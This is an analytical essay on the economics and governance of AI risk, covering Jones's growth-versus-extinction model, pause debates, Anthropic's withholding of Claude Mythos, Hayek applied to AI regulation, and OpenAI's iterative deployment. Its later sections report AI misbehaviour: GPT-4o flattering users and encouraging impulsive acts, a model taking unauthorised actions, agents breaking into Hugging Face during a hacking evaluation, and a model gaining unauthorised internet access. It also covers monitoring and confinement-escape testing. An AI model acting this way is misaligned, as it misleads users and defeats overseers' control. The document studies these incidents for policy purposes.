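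In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. He supposes that AI raises growth in consumption from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient close to 1, society should accept a risk of up to 35 per cent. With a coefficient of 2 the limit drops to 4.9 per cent, and with 3 to 1.9 per cent. At 2 or above, extra wealth loses its value so fast that even infinite consumption would raise the limit little, from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent for a coefficient of 2.

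If AI also halved the death rate, the limit at a coefficient of 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Jones explains that saving lives and risking extinction are "in the same units", while money buys less and less happiness. Anyone who wants to justify large risks from AI therefore has to argue from medical benefits, because the case from economic growth alone is weak.

Jones compares using AI with never using it. He leaves out spending on safety, and grants that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be lowered further. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would dispute. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include pauses. Houlden corrected a coding error in August 2025, and the new code shows that a pause is best for some input values.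 *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that Jones later estimated it would be worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP every year to avert catastrophe from AI.

### Sacks and the eighteen-month pause

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now chairs the president's council on science and technology, said in May 2026 that halting progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the American economy (Bove, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). In June he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, "so really, every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

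In September, Amodei called on the industry to pace frontier AI development. Sacks replied in a post, quoted at length in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, telling OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves, but not to demand regulation in return. He objected to a general pause, saying in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that China would race ahead if everyone stopped. ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, discussed his post and what an eighteen-month pause would sacrifice in "cancer cures and vibe-coding projects" (software that people get an AI to write for them).

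An eighteen-month pause would be two to three times as long as the American lead that Sacks estimated in June. If only American companies paused, China would lead for about a year, and whatever danger lies in the next generation of models would still arrive, so p − q would be small. This objection would not apply if China paused too, but Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join an agreement.

The cancer argument is about B. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, or more than 14 million in eighteen months. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a pause would delay this by the full eighteen months. About 1.5 million more people would then die of cancer. To prevent as many deaths on average, the pause would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe that kills ten million people by 15 percentage points, which is a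 large reduction, but it would have to reduce the probability of one that kills all eight billion people by only about 0.02 points. So even an enormous estimate of the deaths caused by a pause won't turn someone against it if they think extinction is a real possibility and that waiting would make it less likely.

There are also reasons to doubt the figure. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, Emilia Javorsky disputes that superintelligence could solve cancer in the way its promoters describe. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. Even if superintelligence could do this, a drug would still need years of clinical trials. A pause in training new models delays a cure by eighteen months only if researchers are waiting for better models, rather than for trial patients or funding. For the same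 reason, Bostrom himself doubts that near-superintelligent systems would cut death rates quickly. Researchers could also keep using existing models during the pause.

Sacks would rather discipline developers through product liability than through an approval regime. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen strict liability, with rules that start on 9 December. Liability helps correct a company's bias in applying the decision rule, because the company has to count some of the H that would otherwise fall on strangers. It works poorly for the largest harms. A company worth $500 billion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, so it leaves nine-tenths of that harm out of its own calculation.

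### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced such a decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Ball cited when he argued that AI is different. The company said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including one that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Most of the flaws had not been fixed when the company made the announcement. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about a dozen large partners and some 40 other organisations that maintain important software access to the model, with up to $100 million in free use, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

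Customers who couldn't buy Mythos lost only part of its value, because they could still use Anthropic's earlier models and those of its rivals. B is therefore only the difference between Mythos and the next-best model on sale. That difference may be close to nothing for a lawyer summarising contracts, but it was probably larger for programmers and scientists with hard problems. Anthropic lost revenue. Security teams outside the programme may have lost the most, since a small hospital's software also has vulnerabilities and the hospital couldn't use Mythos to find them.

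Glasswing was an attempt at what Graham and Wiener call a risk-superior measure. It gave the model first to the people who would use it to reduce the danger. Delaying the release equally for everyone would have been much worse, because nobody would have repaired anything in the meantime and p would hardly have fallen. Glasswing shifted some risk from large organisations to small ones, although a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

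It is much harder to say how much the delay lowered the probability of a disastrous attack. After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix, and then thousands of organisations have to install it, which takes some of them a year. The fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic was also the main source for what the model could do, and it had an interest in sounding both powerful and responsible, though the partners' willingness to join is some evidence for its claims, as Ball noted.

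We can at least use the rule to calculate how much the delay had to achieve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that outsiders forwent $500 million of value a month for three months and that the feared wave of attacks would have cost $100 billion. To be worthwhile, the delay had to lower the probability of the attacks by at least 1.5 percentage points. That seems a modest reduction to expect from a three-month head start on thousands of serious flaws. If the attacks would have cost only $5 billion, however, the delay would have had to lower the probability by at least 30 points.

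All of this assumes that nobody else was about to offer a similar model. Anthropic seems to have had a real lead in April, though in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is also very capable at hacking. If a rival had been ready to sell an equally capable model a month after Mythos, most of the benefit and most of the danger would have arrived then. Withholding Mythos for two more months would have lost Anthropic sales without protecting many people, unless the rival's safeguards were much worse.

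A delay by one company usually does the public little harm, and its benefits are brief. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no enforcement agency and the developer has a strong reason to end the pause once a competitor catches up. He also thinks leads last only a few months, which limits how much such a pause can improve safety.

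If a law had stopped every developer for the same three months, both the protection and the loss of benefits would have lasted the whole time. Customers would have had no rival to turn to, so B would have been the value of the whole technology's advance rather than one product's. Bostrom also worries that a government moratorium could last longer than it should, or push the work into the military or abroad. A company can tell from its sales figures that it has paused for too long, but under a moratorium no competitor is selling anything that would show how much everyone is missing.

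## Hayek's knowledge problem, for regulators and for firms

Officials who impose a moratorium lack the information that a company gets from its sales figures. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on this kind of gap, arguing that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is dispersed among many people and that nobody can gather it in one place. Critics of AI regulation now say the same about the knowledge needed to regulate AI. But a developer that writes a safety framework is also planning with limited knowledge, so the argument may count against the developer too.

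### The price of tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that nobody knows everything that people want and all the resources available. If someone did, finding the best use for those resources would be a problem of pure logic. He granted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but they would lack knowledge of particular circumstances. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone by next week. Such knowledge is useful, but it isn't in textbooks and soon goes out of date. A planning board that tried to collect it as statistics would lose much of it, because statistics lump together things that differ in place or quality.

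The decision should therefore rest with "the man on the spot", who has the local knowledge. He also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and he can get most of that from prices. Suppose a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a profitable new use for it. Either way, tin becomes more expensive. A firm that makes cans uses less tin or switches to a substitute. The substitute then becomes more expensive, and its other users use less of it too. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce. Hayek thought it very significant that they don't need to know.

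The argument depends on the economy changing. If it never did, a board could eventually collect the facts and draw up a sensible plan.

### Discovery and false precision

In the 1945 article, somebody already has the knowledge that planners need. In a 1968 lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek described competition as a way to discover what nobody yet knows. A race would be pointless if everyone knew the winner beforehand. Similarly, firms compete because nobody knows which product people will want or who can make it most cheaply. Some firms will be wrong, and others learn from their disappointment. Hayek also warned that a majority with the power to stop a few people from experimenting would prevent this discovery.

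Hayek admitted that if nobody knows in advance what competition will find, nobody can check afterwards that it found everything worth finding. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't, and he thought the first had clearly done better. That comparison is good evidence for competition in general, but rather weak evidence about one new industry with a handful of firms.

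In his Nobel Memorial Prize lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) accused economists of treating things as important because they could measure them. Wages and prices depend on more facts than any observer can collect, so an economist can predict only the general pattern. He compared this to a ball game. Someone who knows the rules can predict what kinds of moves the players will make, but to predict the result he would also have to know the state of each player's attention, heart and lungs. Hayek preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to claims of exact knowledge that were probably false. He wanted policymakers to provide good conditions for growth, as a gardener does, rather than shape the result as a craftsman does.

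### The argument against AI regulation

Dickinson, the legal scholar who defends relying on existing law, applies Hayek directly to AI. With its premises set out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A good rule about AI depends on knowing how people will use it, what they will gain and what risks they are willing to accept, as well as on technical facts.
2. This knowledge is dispersed, partly tacit and always changing.
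3. No regulator can gather it in time.
4. Prices and competition let people act on it without anyone gathering it.
5. So rules that a regulator fixes in advance will usually misfire, and do worse than leaving decisions to the people who have the knowledge.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have but can't fully state, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Dickinson illustrates the second line with driverless cars. Legislators would have to understand the sensors and software, how drivers in each place treat the traffic rules, how local roads and weather differ, and how much safety each person would trade for convenience. Some of this knowledge doesn't exist until a person has to choose. Dickinson didn't know how much fire insurance he wanted until he bought a house. As for change, Thierer, Mueller and Tews discussed whether central oversight could keep pace with a technology spreading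 through nearly the whole digital economy, according to R Street Institute's summary. If it can't, legislators have to guess, and when they guess wrong, in Dickinson's words, "Error becomes law."

In a 2025 paper, "AI's Use of Knowledge in Society", the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig questioned the third line. They argued that AI may make local and tacit knowledge easier to record and process centrally, which would weaken Hayek's case for leaving decisions dispersed. They were writing about how firms and economies are organised, but the point also applies to AI laws. Dickinson denies that any legislature could gather enough knowledge, however advanced its AI. His insurance example supports him, since a computer can't collect a preference that someone has yet to form, though it might predict it fairly well. If AI does bring dispersed knowledge together, the companies that run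 the models will probably have it long before a legislature does.

The first line is more vulnerable, because rules differ in how much dispersed knowledge they need. Dickinson says no one knows whether a law against deceptive AI-generated political videos is worth the loss of the good parody it deters. That is fair, since the value of a parody depends on the people who watch it. He also notes that scientists still disagree, after decades of research, about whether moderate drinking is healthy, but nobody has to settle that question before banning the sale of spirits that contain methanol, which can blind people. A rule against releasing a model that gives novices working instructions for a nerve agent is much more like the methanol ban. It depends mainly on scientific facts, which Hayek conceded that experts might know best. Some dispersed knowledge is still relevant, because toxicologists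 have good reasons to ask alarming questions, but the rule doesn't require anyone to know how millions of people want to live.

The fifth line also claims too much, because a rule can work badly and still be better than no rule. Dickinson warns against comparing existing law with an ideal statute that no real legislature would pass, and the same warning applies to comparing a real statute with an ideal market. Hayek said that the market should be judged against what people could achieve by any other available method. By that standard, a clumsy rule may be the best choice where markets do especially badly.

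In an interview summarised by the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Dean Ball argues that people don't yet know enough about the shape and economics of AI to govern it. Early rules could lock in a mistake, such as focusing on rogue AI when the real problem turns out to be concentrated power, or regulating models by the computing power used to train them when it would be better to regulate companies. This kind of ignorance might shrink as the technology matures, whereas Hayek's planner can never get the knowledge needed. Ball's argument therefore supports waiting, or passing laws that expire, more than it supports never regulating.

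### The rules Hayek accepted

Hayek (1944), in *The Road to Serfdom*, distinguished his position from "a dogmatic laissez-faire attitude" and accepted limits on working hours and rules about sanitation. He also wrote that prohibiting certain poisonous substances, or requiring special precautions in their use, was "fully compatible with the preservation of competition". These are ex ante restrictions, and he accepted them only if they affected all potential producers equally, were not a disguised way of controlling prices or output, and had advantages that exceeded their costs.

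Much therefore depends on the form of the restriction. In the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), Hayek distinguished general rules from commands. A general rule applies to an unknown number of people and cases, and people can follow it while pursuing their own purposes. A command directs particular people towards an end that someone else has chosen. A law that banned the release of any model with a specified dangerous ability unless it had specified protections would look like a general rule. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block any model whose risks they judge unacceptable. That power is closer to a command, because a developer can't tell from the law what the officials will decide. Hayek's followers have much better grounds for opposing that power than for opposing such a law.

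Laws that cover only the largest developers are a harder case. In 1944 Hayek required restrictions to apply equally to all producers, which these laws don't do, but in the later book he allowed a rule to apply to a whole class of people as long as it didn't single them out by name.

### Firms as planned orders

In his 1937 article "The Nature of the Firm", Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. Inside a firm, a worker changes departments because a manager tells him to, not because prices have changed. Coase answered that using the market has costs, since somebody has to find out the relevant prices, negotiate, and draw up a contract for each piece of work. An employer avoids many of these costs by hiring people who agree to follow instructions within certain limits. Planning has costs too, and they rise as the firm grows and its managers make more mistakes.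 A firm therefore tends to grow until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying the same thing from outside.

Hayek's distinction between two kinds of order leads to a similar view of the firm. A spontaneous order, such as a market or a language, forms when many people follow general rules for their own purposes, without anyone arranging the result. An organisation is an order somebody arranges for a purpose. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek classed families, farms, firms and governments as organisations, and said that all free societies contain many of them within a larger spontaneous order. He objected to running the whole of society as if it were one organisation. When Anthropic's chief executive delays the training of a model, he is doing the kind of planning that Hayek took for granted in every business.

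Someone running a firm still has a knowledge problem. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek said that only the knowledge of an organisation's managers can affect its decisions. In the later book he said, more realistically, that an organiser has to rely on employees who know things he doesn't. He thought that in all but the simplest organisations, the people in charge should assign the tasks and settle the general methods, then leave the details to those doing the work.

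The executives who approve a Risk Report did not run the tests themselves. An engineer who did might suspect that a test was badly designed or that the model was performing below its ability, but that suspicion may well be lost as several people summarise the results for their superiors. A framework that states the purpose of each test and lets the testers change how it is done will use more of their knowledge than one that fixes every question in advance, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether the company did what it promised.

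### What a developer knows

A developer usually knows much more about its model than any official does. Dickinson argues that the most relevant information, such as how users behave and how a company adjusts its systems, is local, tacit and hard to pass on to the state. Officials have to ask the companies, which give advice that suits them. He cites California's 2018 privacy law, for which legislators relied partly on wording and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. Hayek's argument is about who is best informed, so it strongly supports letting companies write their own safety rules only if knowledge is all that matters. A well-informed company may still have a financial reason to ignore what it knows.

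A developer also knows much less about its customers' circumstances than about its model. To a customer, the company is the distant authority, and the customer is the man on the spot. A pharmacist may ask about the lethal dose of a painkiller because a patient has just swallowed a whole bottle, but a classifier that screens the question has no information about the patient. Anthropic's exemptions for trusted users bring in some of this local knowledge, but only if the pharmacist has applied beforehand. When Anthropic chose some 50 organisations to receive Claude Mythos Preview, it could identify those that maintain widely used software, but it could hardly have known which small hospital with an ageing computer system would have made the best use of the model.

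Prices alone would not have allocated Mythos better, because the seller needs to know what each buyer will use it for. When tin is scarce, a higher price directs it to the people who will pay most, and the seller doesn't need to know their purpose. But with a model that finds security flaws, a gang of extortionists might outbid a hospital. Demand from attackers would raise the price in the same way as demand from defenders, so a company that screens its customers collects information that prices leave out. The fourth line of the argument is therefore false for access to dangerous abilities, at least without some check on who is buying.

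A company's thresholds are forecasts too, so the complaint in Hayek's Nobel lecture applies to them as it does to a regulator's. A company can measure a model's test scores but not how many people want to cause an epidemic, so it may start to treat the score as if it were the risk. METR's figure of 1.97 for the acceleration of AI progress is also more precise than the evidence supports.

Hayek thought people could still predict the general pattern of events without knowing enough to predict the details, and he called such forecasts pattern predictions. For example, someone can reasonably expect that models able to find security flaws without expert help will lead to more attacks, even if they don't know when the attacks will come or whom they will hit. That prediction is enough to justify repairing widely used software and restricting early access to the models, because those measures help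 against many different attacks. It is a weaker basis for safeguards designed around one detailed scenario.

A company can also correct a mistake faster than a legislature can, as Anthropic did when it lengthened its testing interval. So the third part of the argument, that nobody can gather the knowledge in time, is a weaker objection to a self-imposed policy than to a statute, even though the company's first guess may be no better than the legislature's.

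### Rival frameworks as experiments

The best Hayekian case for self-imposed frameworks is that companies can try different ones. If OpenAI's rule against live internet access during frontier training turns out to prevent accidents without slowing research much, its rivals can copy it, and they have lost nothing if it is useless. A regulator that made every developer adopt the same rule in the first year would never see the alternatives.

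A law can keep some of this variety. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks but lets them define the thresholds. This is close to Hayek's advice that a central planner should find a way to leave decisions to the man on the spot. Publication also helps rivals learn from each other, though outsiders will still learn more about what a company promised than about how well its framework worked.

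But the experiments have been too similar to support the argument. Copying is part of discovery when people copy what has succeeded, but developers' frameworks became alike within a few years, before anyone could know which safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Some of the pressure to conform came from governments, as at Seoul, and private standard-setters can add to it. In 1945, Hayek called planning by organised industries a halfway house between central planning and competition, and equated it with monopoly. An agreement among leading developers on how fast to advance would be a modern example.

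A shared standard doesn't always end the experiment. If all developers reported their test results in the same form, outsiders could compare them more easily. A standard that also fixes the thresholds and safeguards does damage the experiment, because it leaves little to compare.

The small number of developers is also a problem. Hayek said in his Nobel lecture that competition produces certain results only among "a fairly large number of acting persons". There are many AI companies, but only a few train models near the frontier. Three or four experiments are better than one, but they are still a small sample for learning what works.

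### Harms without a price

A discovery process also needs bad experiments to fail visibly. A bakery that sells stale bread will soon lose customers. With safety policies, the market is far better at revealing that a policy is too strict than that it is too lax.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's model receives 100 million legitimate requests a day and its safeguards wrongly block one in a thousand. That makes 100,000 wrongly blocked requests a day, or more than 36 million a year, and some of the affected customers will complain or move to a rival. Suppose also that the safeguards would let through one catastrophe every 50 years on average. In most years, the company would get millions of signs that its safeguards were too strict and none that they were too lax. Competition would then help it discover cheaper and less annoying safeguards, which is useful because companies are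 more likely to keep safeguards that don't drive customers away. But competition would reveal very little about whether the safeguards were strong enough.

Comparing two companies' records doesn't help much either. Suppose one company's policy leaves a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and its rival's leaves 2 per cent. If the risks are independent, the probability that neither has a catastrophe in ten years is (0.99 × 0.98)¹⁰, or about 74 per cent, so both would most likely have perfect records. If the laxer company also grew faster because it blocked fewer requests, its policy would look better. Hayek said that competition forces people whose income depends on the market to imitate improvements, but here it could force the more careful company to imitate the riskier policy.

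Hayek wrote in 1944 that the price system fails when the owner of some property doesn't have to pay for the damage it does to others, as with smoke and noise from factories. He thought such cases might require some method other than competition. People who would die in an epidemic that began with a misused AI model are in the same position as the factory's neighbours. Most of them aren't parties to the model's sale, so the subscription price doesn't reflect the danger to them.

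Coase described one possible solution in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960). If a rancher's cattle trample a neighbour's crops, the two can bargain, and if bargaining costs nothing, they will agree on the most valuable use of the land whichever of them has the legal right. Coase stressed that bargaining usually has costs. Bargaining with a company like OpenAI over its safeguards against an AI catastrophe would be close to impossible, because billions of people could be victims and none of them knows who would be.

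Companies and courts could try to create the missing price. If developers were liable for the harm their models cause, they might buy insurance, and an insurer that charged less after a company improved its safeguards would put a price on the improvement before anyone got hurt. This could work quite well for fraud or small cyberattacks, which would soon produce plenty of claims to study. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the insurer would have to rely on the same sort of threat model as the developer. It might also refuse to cover the risk, as ordinary home insurers refuse to cover nuclear accidents. A prediction market, in which people bet on future events, might gather dispersed knowledge about moderate harms, but it would not work for human extinction because nobody would be alive to collect on the bet.

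Bounties are more promising for the narrower purpose of testing safeguards. When Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, it is buying dispersed and partly tacit knowledge from people skilled at finding flaws. If a large reward goes unclaimed for a long time, that is some evidence that the safeguards are hard to defeat, though not of how much damage would follow if somebody defeated them.

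A regulator couldn't observe the missing price either. Officials judging a model's safeguards would depend on tests and threat models much like the developer's, and often on the developer's own. But they wouldn't lose sales by being strict, which matters more when the market can't correct a company that is too lax. The drug lag suggests they would tend to be too strict instead.

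## OpenAI's iterative deployment

A developer learns very little from competition about whether its safeguards are too lax. OpenAI thinks it can learn more by releasing its models gradually and watching how people use them. It calls this iterative deployment, and releases successive models to the public so that society can learn from their use as well. This approach probably has more in common with permissionless innovation than any other idea behind developers' safety policies.

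### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page of fairly coherent text by predicting one word after another. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it withheld the full version and published one about 8 per cent as large. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls this an experiment and says the company wasn't sure the decision was right. Other researchers could build a similar model, but OpenAI hoped that few would publish one at first and that people would have more time to discuss the implications.

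In May the company adopted what it called staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions and study the effects of each before publishing the next. The second version came out that month, the third in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how people might misuse GPT-2. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that 72 per cent of readers in one group thought its news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the third version, could still change its plan. A group at the Middlebury Institute then showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI still released the full model. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

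It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented anything. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2, so a determined propagandist may not have needed OpenAI's version. The delay seems to have done little damage. OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), credits staged release with allowing time between models to weigh risks and benefits. According to MIT Technology Review, the company judged both staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

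### The case for many small steps

OpenAI defended the idea at length in a 2023 essay, "Planning for AGI and beyond". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The argument that OpenAI made there runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can work out in advance everything that will go wrong when people use a powerful new model.
2. Real use reveals much of what tests and theories miss.
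3. People and institutions adapt better when they have time and firsthand experience.
4. An error with a weak model usually does less harm than the same error with a strong one.
5. So it is better to release a series of slightly stronger models, correcting errors along the way, than a single very strong one.

OpenAI supported the first premise by pointing out that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It wanted to avoid situations in which developers have only "one shot to get it right".

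The advantage of small steps depends on how harm grows with the size of each step. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm from a new model's errors grows with the square of its improvement, because a bigger improvement brings more problems and makes each of them worse. A single improvement of ten units then does 10² = 100 units of harm, while ten improvements of one unit do 10 × 1² = 10. If harm grew only in proportion to the improvement, the total would be 10 either way, and small steps would not reduce it.

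The lower figure also assumes that people deal with the problems of each model before the next one arrives. If ten models come out in a year and society needs two years to adjust, the result is closer to a single jump, so a company can take small steps and still go too fast. OpenAI accepted in 2023 that AI developers might need to slow down together at critical moments. In a later statement of its goals, it supported giving an international organisation the means to coordinate such a slowdown.

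A small improvement in a model's ability can also cause a large increase in danger. If a model can complete nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack, an attacker still needs an expert for the last one, but may not need the expert with a slightly better model.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases its case for iterative deployment on an expectation of steady progress toward AGI, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company explained that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the original GPT-2 announcement, accused the company of rewriting its history, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 already was iterative deployment, as The Decoder reports. He is right about the period from May 2019 onwards,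 but that February the company had withheld the model without promising to publish any larger version.

Brundage's other complaint matters more. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the new statement tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would put the burden of proof roughly where Thierer puts it.

### Comparison with permissionless innovation

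| Question | Permissionless innovation | OpenAI's iterative deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Why does progress matter? | Innovation is the main source of human well-being. | Intelligence has produced most human progress, but doesn't guarantee that more will follow. |
| How do people learn to make a technology safe? | By trying it and correcting mistakes. | In the same way, with testing before release as well. |
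| Will society adapt? | Usually. | Yes, if the changes come gradually enough. |
| When should a developer hold back? | Only when someone makes a compelling case of serious harm. | When a model reaches a capability threshold, until the safeguards are good enough. |
| Whose permission does it need? | No public official's. | Its own leadership's. |

OpenAI and Thierer agree most closely about learning. OpenAI says it learns about safety from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", and Thierer holds the same view. They also agree that people can correct many problems later. But OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its decisions would need much more caution than society usually applies to new technologies, so it rejects the usual default for AI. It also listed time to put regulation in place as a benefit of moving gradually, whereas Thierer hopes that adaptation will make most such regulation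 unnecessary.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires internal permission to release some models. It doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, the same requirement also applies during development. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders decide, and they may refuse to release a finished model. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI is much freer to release models below the thresholds first and correct problems later.

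### The sycophancy update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began switching ChatGPT to an updated version of its default model, GPT-4o, and it finished on Friday. The new version flattered users. They complained that it praised almost any idea and went along with delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025), and OpenAI later admitted that it also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

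OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the last phase of training, in which the company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to give more high-scoring ones. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the score. People often like to hear that they are right, so this probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the clicks and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

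The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured flattery. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it launched the update in line with the users' approval.

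Real use revealed in three days what the tests had missed. But testers had noticed something before the launch, so OpenAI didn't need hundreds of millions of people to learn that it had a problem. The small trial, which was iterative deployment in miniature, misled the company because it measured whether users liked the model, and the model's fault was that it was too ingratiating.

The correction was quick because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and could put the old version back. It couldn't have done that with GPT-2 after publishing the weights. Restoring the old version didn't help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped a medicine because the chatbot encouraged it. The fault was also easy for users to see and complain about, whereas somebody who gets good instructions for making a poison has no reason to report it.

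Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates first, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the numbers look good. These controls all apply before release, so in this case trial and error led the company towards more restraint in advance. The company also limited its reliance on trial and error. It would use real-world use to help find subtle problems, such as changes in tone, but would test extensively for known severe risks before launch.

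### Harm before any release

By 2026 OpenAI was applying the same method inside the company. It gave some employees an unreleased model that could work by itself for very long periods. When the model took actions that nobody had authorised, OpenAI withdrew it, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The company said the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

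That month, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face was not part of the evaluation. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the attack as part of an attempt to complete a task. The harm came before any release, so no schedule of gradual releases could have prevented it.

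Iterative deployment controls how many people a new model can affect, and it assumes that a model affects hardly anyone before the company deploys it. OpenAI's precautions reflected this assumption. OpenAI retested the safeguards that were on its public products at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. Its customers therefore had protection that outsiders lacked during the evaluation. OpenAI also didn't monitor every training run in which models used tools.

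Confinement is supposed to keep the errors in such tests small. But the company can't choose how much damage a model will do after escaping a test, as it can choose how many customers get a new model.

### Pauses and restricted access

OpenAI first stopped research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was shifting resources towards safety. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays". The new monitoring alone needs roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff are supposed to pause the monitored activity if they can't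 show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alarm is false.

In September a research model gained limited, unauthorised internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents look for ways to escape their own confinement, then repaired the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further flaws during a pilot review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other outside groups would assess its models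 and safeguards from inside the company.

Between the two pauses, OpenAI released the Critical-rated GPT-6 Astra. It staged the release by user, rather than by model size as it had with GPT-2. Most customers got a heavily restricted version, and at first only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking abilities. In tests where people or programs tried to trick it into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Further safeguards have to catch the rest. OpenAI expected these to block some legitimate work too, and planned to loosen them as it learned more. It did the same in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a few vetted customers got it first, and that OpenAI's researchers had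 already used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser.

OpenAI treated Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, more strictly and shelved the public release planned for October. The company made this decision itself, whereas it had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The need for internal approval can evidently stop a release, at least after a bad summer for the company.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

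In late September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that included safety cases as a goal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long relied on them. OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as in those fields. The guidelines covered only training, not how employees or the public use a model.

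A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Brundage feared in 2025 that the burden would fall on those warning of harm, which is where Thierer recommends putting it. Wildavsky's objection that nobody can guarantee a new trial will be free of error has less force here, because a safety case only has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, though it leaves open who decides what is acceptable.

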